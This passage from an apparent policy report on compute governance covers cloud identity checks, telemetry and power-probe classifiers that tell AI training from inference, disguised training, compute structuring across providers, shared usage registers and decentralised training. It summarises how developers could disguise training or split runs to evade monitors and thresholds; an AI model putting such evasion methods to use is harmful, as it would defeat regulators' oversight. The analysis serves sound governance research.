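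Interconnected acknowledges that restricted companies already hide behind subsidiaries and shell companies. It suggests automatically reporting any unknown customer that suddenly starts using AI chips. This would catch some front companies, but it would also flag many new start-ups and miss an established intermediary such as Megaspeed, which would not look new.

Researchers could easily test GPU clouds the way Findley and colleagues tested agents. They could request the same cluster while posing as a local start-up, a company with hidden Chinese owners and a reseller that refuses to name its clients, then compare the questions they received. No such experiment appears to have been published. Without one, the evidence on agents and banks suggests that compute providers' identity checks may also fail, but it doesn't show how often.

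### Stolen and borrowed accounts

A thief who takes over a verified account can use the machines without passing an identity check. Requiring better documents at sign-up doesn't prevent this, because the provider identified the owner correctly and someone else is now using the account. A fraudster can also open a new account with a stolen card. 3D Secure, which has the card issuer verify the cardholder, makes that harder, but it doesn't stop someone from logging in to an existing account with a stolen password.

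Contracts mainly settle who is responsible for misuse of an account. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* holds the customer responsible for violations by anyone using the account, "with or without Customer's permission". This gives customers a reason to protect their passwords, but it doesn't identify intruders. San Francisco Compute requires customers to report unauthorised access and can suspend an account if it suspects a third party is using the login.

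Stolen accounts are better suited to short jobs than to training a large model, because the owner is likely to notice the bill. A thief could spend up to $1,920 a day on a Runpod account at the default limit. A company that rents thousands of chips may take longer to notice that a few servers are doing someone else's work. AWS recommends that an account's main user have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

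A verified company could also share its login with a restricted one for a fee, and it would have no reason to report the activity. San Francisco Compute's terms forbid account sharing, but to detect it, a provider would have to look for changes in login locations or patterns of use, which identity documents don't show.

### Deterrence and records

Defenders of identity checks argue that the checks also discourage people from trying. The shell-company experiment can't measure this, since it has no data on criminals who never tried because they expected to be asked for a passport. It does suggest that deterrence is weak wherever buyers can easily try another seller. Someone who wants a single server can keep looking until they find a lax provider, but a buyer who needs 30,000 chips has few alternatives and would risk exposing the plan with each attempt.

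Identity checks also help after a violation. An agent that keeps a certified passport copy can give it to the police, even if the client looked harmless. An agent that asks for nothing can't help, as one explained to the researchers: "no information is taken, so none can be given."

A compute provider's files can be useful even when the customer lied. A false company name may still come with a real payment, a login address and a contact who negotiated the contract. Investigators can compare these details with other providers' records to find the same buyer's other accounts, though by then the buyer may already have its finished model.

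## Experiments on detecting what a customer is running

An identity check shows who rents the chips, but not what they run on them. A company that says it needs GPUs for a chatbot could use them to train a new model. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers classify workloads using data they mostly already have, such as power draw, without reading customers' code. In 2026, several researchers tested this on real chips, including cases where someone tried to hide the training.

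### Why training looks different from inference

Inference, such as answering a question, needs only a forward pass, which sends the input through the model's layers one after another. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the model's error, and an optimiser update, which adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much per token as inference. A developer can spread this extra work over time but can't train without it.

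Power draw dips briefly during the optimiser update, because the chip spends most of that time moving numbers to and from memory instead of calculating. In large training runs, the whole cluster's power also rises and falls about once a second, because the chips calculate together and then exchange results before the next step. Inference is usually less regular, since users send requests at different times.

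High power draw alone doesn't prove that a chip is training. Prefill, the stage of inference when the model reads the prompt, keeps the chip's calculating units busy in much the same way as training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much the chip calculated for each byte it moved. In 101 of them, the result fell within the range for training. A detector therefore has to look at how the signals change over time.

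### Nine readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari built such a detector from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report. The readings cover how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip. Software collected them once a second without noticeably slowing the job. An earlier method that used more detailed counters added at least 1,200% to the running time, which no commercial provider would accept.

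The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, using up to eight GPUs at a time.

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to look like inference or non-AI work |
| Inference | 352 | Chat models, speech recognition, image generation |
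| Other | 185 | Scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each window as training or not. They repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth.

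The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows (its false-positive rate). Five-second windows worked almost as well, so a provider could get a result quickly.

The classifier also worked on GPU models missing from its training data. When trained on eight of the nine models, it was over 99% accurate on the one left out, whichever that was. A classifier trained only on a consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre chips. A provider would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, but not from every new chip.

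### Training in disguise

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then designed ways to disguise training, tested them on the classifier, and retrained it on the results. They produced 20 families of disguise. The original classifier, trained only on ordinary jobs, missed one family entirely and caught others less than a fifth of the time. Once retrained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught every new run of the same kind.

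A provider can't expect to have examples of every disguise, so the more useful test left out one whole family at a time.

| Disguises the classifier had not learned from | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Average of 18 families designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| Families that spread the work over several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Hardest family | 42.6% |

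The averages give every family equal weight, but someone hiding a training run would choose the one that worked best. The result for the hardest case is therefore a better indication of how the classifier would perform against a determined opponent. That opponent would also need to know how the classifier works, which Rahman and Tajdari compare to stealing it from the regulator. Because they have released their own classifier, a regulator would need to train a different version and keep it secret.

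Disguising a job can also increase the power used by the rest of the computer. The researchers measured one computer's total power draw at the wall and compared it with the GPU's own power reading. The difference was 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs but 180–230 watts for some disguised jobs, which made the computer's main processor work harder. A provider that already measures power for each server could make the same comparison.

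### A probe on the power cable

Readings from inside the chip pass through software that the person being checked might control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the cables that power a single Nvidia H200. The probe took about 10 million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and 680 recordings of disguised training.

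Their classifier sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

The researchers tried four disguises, testing each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. The researchers then added a rule that looks for the dip during the optimiser update, which raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. They designed this rule after studying that disguise, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would handle a new one.

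Gargiulo and Kulp compare this disguise with Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. They misquote the earlier paper's average for unseen disguises as 98.2%, which is that paper's overall accuracy.

Disguising the training also made it slower. In the four models for which the paper gives figures, it reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 28–69%. The customer would need to rent the chips for longer to do the same work:

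1 ÷ (1 − 0.28) ≈ 1.4 times as long

1 ÷ (1 − 0.69) ≈ 3.2 times as long

If the same penalty applied to a 10^26 FLOP run that normally costs $190 million, disguising the run would raise its cost to between $260 million and $610 million. The largest model in the experiment had only 21 billion parameters and ran on one chip, so the penalty for a frontier model could be quite different. A small company fine-tuning an existing model might accept a threefold increase, because its bill is small to begin with.

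### Checking what the customer declared

A provider could instead ask customers what they plan to run and then check for anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a current probe on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work, which was prefill, decode and idling, so it needed no examples of training, disguised or not.

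The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 short episodes of training within declared inference. When run continuously, the detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server is still uncertain.

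The method also depends on honest and complete recordings. Work that the customer declared but the verifier forgot to record can set off constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. If hidden training gets into the recordings, the detector may treat it as normal. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and testing the monitor with known training. The recordings also need to cover several days. In one test, with a recording from a single day, the detector raised alarms on 29% of the same work on other days.

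This would suit a customer that runs one model all year better than a cloud company whose tenants change their software every week. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson's detector reacted to non-AI work almost as strongly as to training, so an alarm might mean that a customer forgot to declare a scientific simulation.

Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his recordings. The one trained on disguised training runs labelled all the prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. His measuring equipment differed from theirs, which may explain some of these errors. Still, some inference services use dedicated servers for prefill, and a provider that relied on the first classifier would flag all of those servers.

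### From eight chips to a data centre

Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested anything close to a frontier training run. The largest job in either experiment used eight GPUs, whereas a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 32,000 H100s. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognise because the chips must exchange so much data. Their results on eight-GPU servers support this, but they did not test several servers connected by a network. They also tested only Nvidia GPUs, so the results may not apply to the Google and Amazon chips that Anthropic rents in large numbers.

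In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole data centre. Their method needs only two power readings a second and follows the once-a-second rhythm of training even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a main training run.

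The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods. But a real run lasts for weeks, and one day of monitoring caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another disguise, which was easier to catch, required 267% more.

These results are promising for long training runs, but the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. They based the training part of the simulation on published data and designed the inference part themselves. Other regular work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, might also set off the detector.

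Power readings are less useful for working out how much computing a customer has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relationship:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on the number format and the data, so the same power reading can correspond to different amounts of work. For example, a chip drawing 500 watts above its overhead could be doing 10^15 operations a second at 0.5 picojoules each, or half as many at 1 picojoule each.

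In the worst case for Nvidia's A100, an inspector using power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs some formats faster than others. It fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. A compute provider can already use a customer's bill to calculate the most computation the customer could have done, so power readings are more useful to it for telling training from inference.

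### How often a flag would be right

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if covert training is rare. Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 jobs and 1% of them are covert training, while the rest involve no training at all. With Rahman and Tajdari's recall of 98.9% and false-positive rate of 3.06%:

100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 covert jobs flagged

9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 innocent jobs flagged

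99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

Only about one flag in four is right. The result depends heavily on how common covert training is.

| Share of jobs that are covert training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

If all 100 covert jobs in the 1% case used the hardest disguise, the classifier would catch only about 43 of them, and about one in eight of its flags would be correct.

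The calculation treats each job as a single decision, but Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rates on 30-second windows. A job that runs for a day contains 2,880 windows. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a day-long job that involves no training would have about 88 flagged windows, so a provider that acted on a single flag would suspect almost every customer. Waiting until most windows over several hours looked like training would remove most false alarms if the errors were random. However, some inference jobs look like training all day, and longer monitoring wouldn't clear them. The error rate for whole jobs is still unknown.

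A provider can also raise the classifier's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more training. Checking only customers with hundreds or thousands of chips would help too, because staff would have fewer jobs to review and could call the customer. With error rates like these, a flag is a good reason to ask the customer about a job, but weak grounds for suspending an account.

### False readings and hidden purposes

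Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. This is reasonable when a customer rents an ordinary virtual machine and the provider collects the readings from outside it. A customer who rents bare metal controls the operating system and could report false readings. A data-centre operator trying to deceive a government would have even more control.

For such cases, Rahman and Tajdari call for counter readings that the operator can't alter, a digital signature on the data, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues say in their paper on covert compute that tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software do not yet exist. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. Fitting one to each of 32,000 chips would be a large job, so meters for whole racks or buildings are more practical.

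No sensor in these experiments can reveal a job's purpose. Training a model to read medical scans and training one to find software flaws involve the same basic steps. The signals also don't show who owns the customer or whether the model is dangerous. Most training on rented chips is legal, so detecting it matters only if the customer reported a different use or a rule limits what the customer may train.

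The US remote access rule of November 2026 covers running models as well as training them, so telling the two apart doesn't settle whether an operator needs a licence. A provider would need a different classifier to check whether work falls under the rule's exemption for recommender systems, because the experiments sorted work only into training, inference and other computing.

### Constitutional limits on looking further

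A government might want providers to inspect customers' data to learn what a job is for. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that forcing providers to do so could violate the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches, and its First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally apply to private companies. A provider that investigates a customer for its own business reasons can pass what it finds to the government. But courts may treat the provider as a government agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Lu compares this with the rules on child sexual abuse images. US law requires online companies to report the images they find but not to look for them, and several courts have decided that companies that scan voluntarily are not government agents. The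 Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal similarly would have required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them. A law that ordered providers to examine training data would be harder to defend.

The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encrypting data is like locking it in a briefcase, so customers who encrypt their data can expect the government to get a warrant. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees and compares encryption to writing in a foreign language, which has never given a text constitutional protection. Courts have not settled the question for cloud data, and they disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service.

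Lu's First Amendment argument concerns the provider. The government can usually require a company to disclose plain facts, such as a customer's name or the length of a training run. Courts might look more strictly at a requirement to say whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, because that calls for a judgement. Lu thinks an order to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because it would force the company to express a view on privacy that it rejects. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts resolved the question. Other scholars reply that software which only performs a task isn't speech, which makes this the less certain part of Lu's case.

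### Do billing and power data reveal any content?

Supporters of monitoring can reply that they don't need the customer's data. Bills show how much computing a customer bought, and power readings help show whether it was used for training. Lu accepts much of this. She expects courts to treat usage records like the phone numbers a caller dials, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 were not private because the caller had shared them with the phone company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a 1976 decision that applied the same reasoning to bank records.

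The Supreme Court has since narrowed this exception. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the justices ruled 6–3 in Chatrie v. United States in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from a company. Customers could now argue that other digital records deserve protection too. But location data can reveal where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor, while a company's monthly chip-hours reveal little about anyone's private life, so Lu's concession probably still holds for billing records. Courts have yet to consider detailed power data.

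The claim that power data contains no content is most defensible for slow readings. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters, read once a second, don't give access to a model's weights or training data. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes readings millions of times faster, and they cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's design, its weights or even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked with far fewer readings, so a regulator could limit how much detail the probe records.

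The type of work a customer runs can be a trade secret. Some providers compete with the developers they serve, and an alert that a customer has begun a large training run could help a provider plan its own releases. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recommends collecting only a small set of facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold. It would also allow snapshots of model weights, which are far more sensitive than billing records. A law could restrict providers to using monitoring data for compliance and require them to delete it after a fixed time.

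These constitutional protections matter mainly for American companies and for computing in the United States. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners' property abroad, so a Chinese tenant in a Malaysian data centre would have to rely on local law or its contract.

### Proving compliance without showing the data

Cloud providers encrypt data while they store it and send it over a network. Normally, a chip has to decrypt the data to work on it, and someone with control of the machine might then be able to read it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a protected part of the hardware that even the provider can't look into. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it, according to Lu.

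This makes it harder for a provider to inspect a customer's model, but the same hardware could help the customer prove that it followed the rules. The basic method is attestation, in which the hardware vouches for the software it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When a job starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key.
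3. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has approved.
4. The approved program counts the customer's computing and reports a single answer, such as whether the total is below 10^26 FLOP.

The regulator would learn that the customer had stayed below the limit without seeing the model or the data. Lu thinks such methods could avoid much of the constitutional conflict, because nobody would have to break the encryption. The signed answer would also avoid the classifier's false alarms, because the program would count the operations directly.

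Someone would first have to check that the approved program counts correctly and that customers can't get around it. Developers change their training software constantly, so it would be easier to approve a small counting program than every new version of that software. The chip's protections would also have to withstand attack, especially if the customer or operator had physical access to the hardware.

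Attestation also covers only the chips that take part. A customer could run the approved program on one cluster while training an undeclared model on another, so the regulator would need a complete list of the chips the customer rents from every provider.

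## Splitting work among providers and small clusters

A customer can avoid a compute threshold by dividing a large job so that no single account or provider reaches it. Researchers call this compute structuring. Their knowledge of it comes from arguments and simulations rather than real cases.

### A term borrowed from banking

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Depositing $9,000 at a time to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. A bank can notice one customer making repeated deposits just under the limit. If the customer uses several banks, each bank sees only the deposits made there, but all of them report suspicious activity to the Treasury, which can combine the reports.

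A compute provider can add up the chip-hours a customer uses across its accounts with that provider, and compare payment details and login addresses to find accounts that belong together. It can't see what the same customer rents from a competitor, and no agency collects the figures from all providers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to work together to limit evasion. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, they also advised monitoring customers below the threshold for signs that they are splitting their work to stay under it.

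### The case that detection is feasible

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three ways a customer can hide a large training run. The customer can train in stages, moving the partly trained model to a new account or provider each time. It can train on several providers at once and exchange updates between them. Or it can disguise the training as other work. Seferis and Fist consider training in stages the easiest and cheapest, because the training hardly changes.

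Their argument that regulators could detect all three rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and chip activity without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers share key facts about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

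The first assumption is reasonable for a run in one place, but a customer who splits the work can also use smaller providers. The second is closest to current practice. Seferis and Fist treat the third as largely true already, but many providers ask a new customer for little more than contact details and a way to pay. The fourth would need a new system.

The detection method first sorts jobs by comparing each one with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because a customer may have split one run into many jobs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

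The method then adds up all of a customer's jobs that might be training. It combines jobs that follow one another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, the regulator inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three years to train and be out of date when it was finished. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation, that works out as:

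10^26 ÷ (3 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP a second

1.06 × 10^18 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2,600 H100s

A company that rented 3,000 H100s for a week to adapt an existing model would exceed this limit, although it would use less than 1% of the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that only a few companies can afford frontier training. But the week's rental would cost about $1.4 million at October 2026 neocloud prices, which many more companies could afford.

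| Form of structuring | Why the method should detect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training in stages | Splitting a run doesn't change its total compute | The regulator must know that the accounts belong together |
| Training on several providers at once | The parts have to exchange large updates at regular intervals | Newer training methods exchange much less data |
| Disguised training | Fake activity adds to the real work but can't reduce it | Limits low enough to catch it also catch ordinary jobs |

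Seferis and Fist reached these results by reasoning through each case and did not test the method on data from real providers. The method also depends on the first step, because a job that the provider wrongly sorts as harmless never enters the total. They reduce this risk by counting every doubtful job, which leaves inspectors more work. A trained classifier could reduce the number of jobs to inspect but, as Rahman and Tajdari found, might miss a disguise that was not in its training data.

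Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently. For example, a developer might train specialised sub-networks, called experts, separately and join them into one model at the end. Researchers have tried this with small models but not at the frontier.

### Why a RAND study found gaps

A June 2025 study of cloud monitoring by RAND, an American research institute, reached a less reassuring result. It uses game theory, which models how opponents choose their moves in anticipation of each other's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays the study's example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, the developer could have presented the training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

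Splitting the work this way succeeds if the monitor judges each job separately. Seferis and Fist assume instead that someone knows who is behind every job and can add up the jobs that belong together. Even their method might not catch pieces this small. Each is a hundredth of their 10^24 limit, so only its speed or its network connections could identify it as potential training.

BLOOM was also far smaller than the models that US thresholds were meant to cover. A developer would need 10,000 jobs of 10^22 FLOP, at about $19,000 each, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Hiding the links between 10,000 rentals would be much harder than hiding the links between 58.

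The studies also differ in what providers would have to measure. Seferis and Fist rely mainly on records that providers already keep. The RAND study proposes recognising AI work by its share of multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step in a neural network's calculations. That requires readings from inside the chip, which a provider may not have when it rents out bare metal.

RAND does not tie identity checks to a compute threshold, because the checks are meant to show who the customer is and what it intends. Checks that begin only at a threshold would miss a customer who splits its work to stay below it. No one could link smaller customers' accounts unless providers had at least basic ownership information about them.

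### What a shared register would reveal

Suppose one person controls four companies, and each rents chips from a different provider. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and each provider sends a warning when a customer reaches 50% of it.

| Provider | Customer | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Company 1 | 20 million on H100s | 2.88 × 10^25 | 29% |
| B | Company 2 | 18 million on H100s | 2.59 × 10^25 | 26% |
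| C | Company 3 | 17 million on H100s | 2.45 × 10^25 | 24% |
| D | Company 4 | 8 million on B300s | 2.58 × 10^25 | 26% |
| All four | Same beneficial owner | 63 million | 1.05 × 10^26 | 105% |

No provider has a reason to send a warning. A register that groups usage by beneficial owner shows that the four companies have passed the threshold together. It has to convert the chip-hours to FLOP first, because the B300s do more than twice as much work per hour as H100s. Without the conversion, the companies' 63 million chip-hours would appear to fall below the threshold, which is equivalent to 69.4 million H100-hours.

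The result depends on what the providers know about ownership. If the owner held only 20% of Company 4 and hid their control of it, provider D might not record them, since most schemes cover only stakes of 25% or more. The register would then show 79% of the threshold.

The register could also combine unrelated companies. If an investment fund owned 30% of each of five AI start-ups, the five could appear to be one very large customer. The register would need to distinguish between owning part of a company and controlling it, and staff would have to examine a match before anyone acted on it. Even companies under common control may have used the chips for separate experiments or for inference.

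To support this calculation, the register would need to hold:

- a reliable identifier for each customer and each beneficial owner, including the size of the owner's stake and any other form of control
- the names of resellers and, where known, their customers
- the model and number of chips, with start and end dates
- chip-hours, and the utilisation used to convert them to FLOP
- the provider's judgement of whether each job might be training
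- for jobs that run at the same time, how much data they send to other sites.

The dates would let the operator count usage within a fixed period. The register would not need code, training data or prices.

According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal covered much of this information, but providers would have kept routine records themselves and reported only the training runs they knew about. A register also needs records of customers who appear too small to matter.

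### Keeping the register from competitors

A provider that could search the register for chip-hours by customer would learn which of its rivals' customers to approach and how busy the rivals' data centres were. US and EU competition law restricts the exchange of such information between competitors. A government agency or an independent body would therefore be better suited than the providers to run the register. Providers could submit records without being able to read one another's.

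Alerts could also reveal too much to providers. If the register's operator told provider A that Company 1 belonged to a group above the threshold, A would learn that the group had other suppliers, which would be useful to a provider that competes with its customers. The operator could avoid this by contacting the customer itself and telling the provider only if the provider had to suspend the account.

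Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. A provider could turn an owner's passport number into a code, and two providers using the same number would get the same code. A simple code would protect the owner poorly because a computer can try every possible passport number until one produces the same code. Adding a key to the calculation would prevent this as long as the key stayed secret. An owner who used two passports would still appear as two people.

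Keeping all usage records in one register also creates a target for hackers and for officials who might misuse the data. Since Lu expects the US Constitution to give these records little protection, the law creating the register would have to limit who may search it and how long the operator keeps the records.

### Training over slow connections

Splitting a training run across providers used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. In a common method called data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights so the copies stay identical. Data centres have special high-speed connections for this.

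An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for training a large model across separate sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange of data between sites would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

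Low-communication training reduces the delay by letting each group take many steps alone before it exchanges its accumulated changes with the others. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges, though performance fell slightly. Low-communication training can also compress what the groups send, by using fewer bits for each number or holding back the smallest changes for a later exchange.

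But the copies drift apart while they train separately, which makes training less efficient as the number of groups grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight is about equivalent to cutting the training compute by a third. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters, shows how far compression can go. Its developers compressed each exchange 146-fold with little loss of quality. At 32 bits per parameter, the uncompressed changes would take up:

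72.7 × 10^9 × 4 bytes ≈ 291 GB

291 ÷ 146 ≈ 2 GB

Seferis and Fist argued that exchanges would remain large enough to detect even after a thousandfold reduction in traffic. But 2 GB is about the size of a film, and many cloud customers transfer more than that every day. A provider could still look for transfers that recur at regular intervals between the same addresses. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write that this might work but would be difficult without information from other providers, and that customers could probably mask the pattern. In one run, the groups exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

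### How large these models have become

By late 2025 the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the largest models of the time required. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that roughly 20 participants, each with eight B200s, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers say it performs about as well as models trained in a single data centre with similar or greater compute.

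About three months later, developers tested a larger model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes training it, with 100 billion parameters, on 48 older GPUs in five American data centres. The system ran about 65% as fast as it would have with all the chips in one place. The developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because they wanted to test the system rather than produce a useful model. Cruz believes it was the largest such run over the open internet, although the company 0G says its own DiLoCoX framework had reached 107 billion parameters in 2025.

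The number of parameters can therefore be a misleading guide to progress. Training compute is roughly six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × 10^11 × 1.1 × 10^9 ≈ 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.5% |
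| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.0007% |

Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its participants' roughly 160 B200s have a combined TPP of about 5.8 million, so a Chinese customer could rent that many in one foreign data centre without reaching the threshold in the November 2026 US rule.

The scale of these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, where volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, that network could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. It was probably less suited to AI training than this total suggests,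 because protein simulations have different hardware requirements.

### One coordinator or none

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own computing power and nobody is in overall control.

Large companies already use distributed training, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) proposes combining European data centres in the same way. Data exchange between distant clusters is therefore not in itself evidence of evasion.

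A shared register is well suited to distributed training, because one organisation is behind all the rentals. It would be much less useful for decentralised training. Twenty participants, each with a different owner, would appear as 20 small customers, and each could truthfully say that it controlled only its own machines. Their usage would never count towards the same total.

Decentralised training is also harder to stop. If a provider suspends one participant, the others can continue and accept a replacement. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised, although some aimed to. Covenant-72B let anyone join without approval, but a known organisation, Covenant AI, was behind the project, so a government would have had someone to contact.

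Low-communication training changes where developers can use chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain relevant. They also see benefits in decentralised training, which could let models train on private data that stays with its owner and could reduce the concentration of power in a few companies.

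### Smaller clusters and patient developers

A developer that owns its chips could also divide them among sites too small to attract a regulator's attention. Rahman (2026) simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that a determined developer could exceed existing compute thresholds while keeping every site below the proposed limits on clusters, though the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run. The simulation relies on small experiments, so its estimates for the largest runs are uncertain.

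Rahman also examines how long a developer would be willing to wait. A slow run eventually loses to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. The longest sensible training time is one divided by the combined annual growth rates of all three. At current rates, using natural logarithms of the yearly increases:

chips 0.31 + methods 1.10 + spending 1.25 = 2.66

1 ÷ 2.66 ≈ 0.38 years, or about four and a half months

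If an international agreement slowed AI progress sharply, the limit would rise to about two years. Seferis and Fist's speed limit assumes that developers are in a hurry, and such an agreement would weaken that assumption. The stricter the rules on AI development, the more a developer could gain from a slow, hidden run.

### Countermeasures

Rahman doubts that governments could find such runs by monitoring internet traffic. Encryption hides the content, and an ordinary home connection could carry the data exchanged. He prefers countermeasures that make a hidden run more expensive or give more people a chance to notice it.

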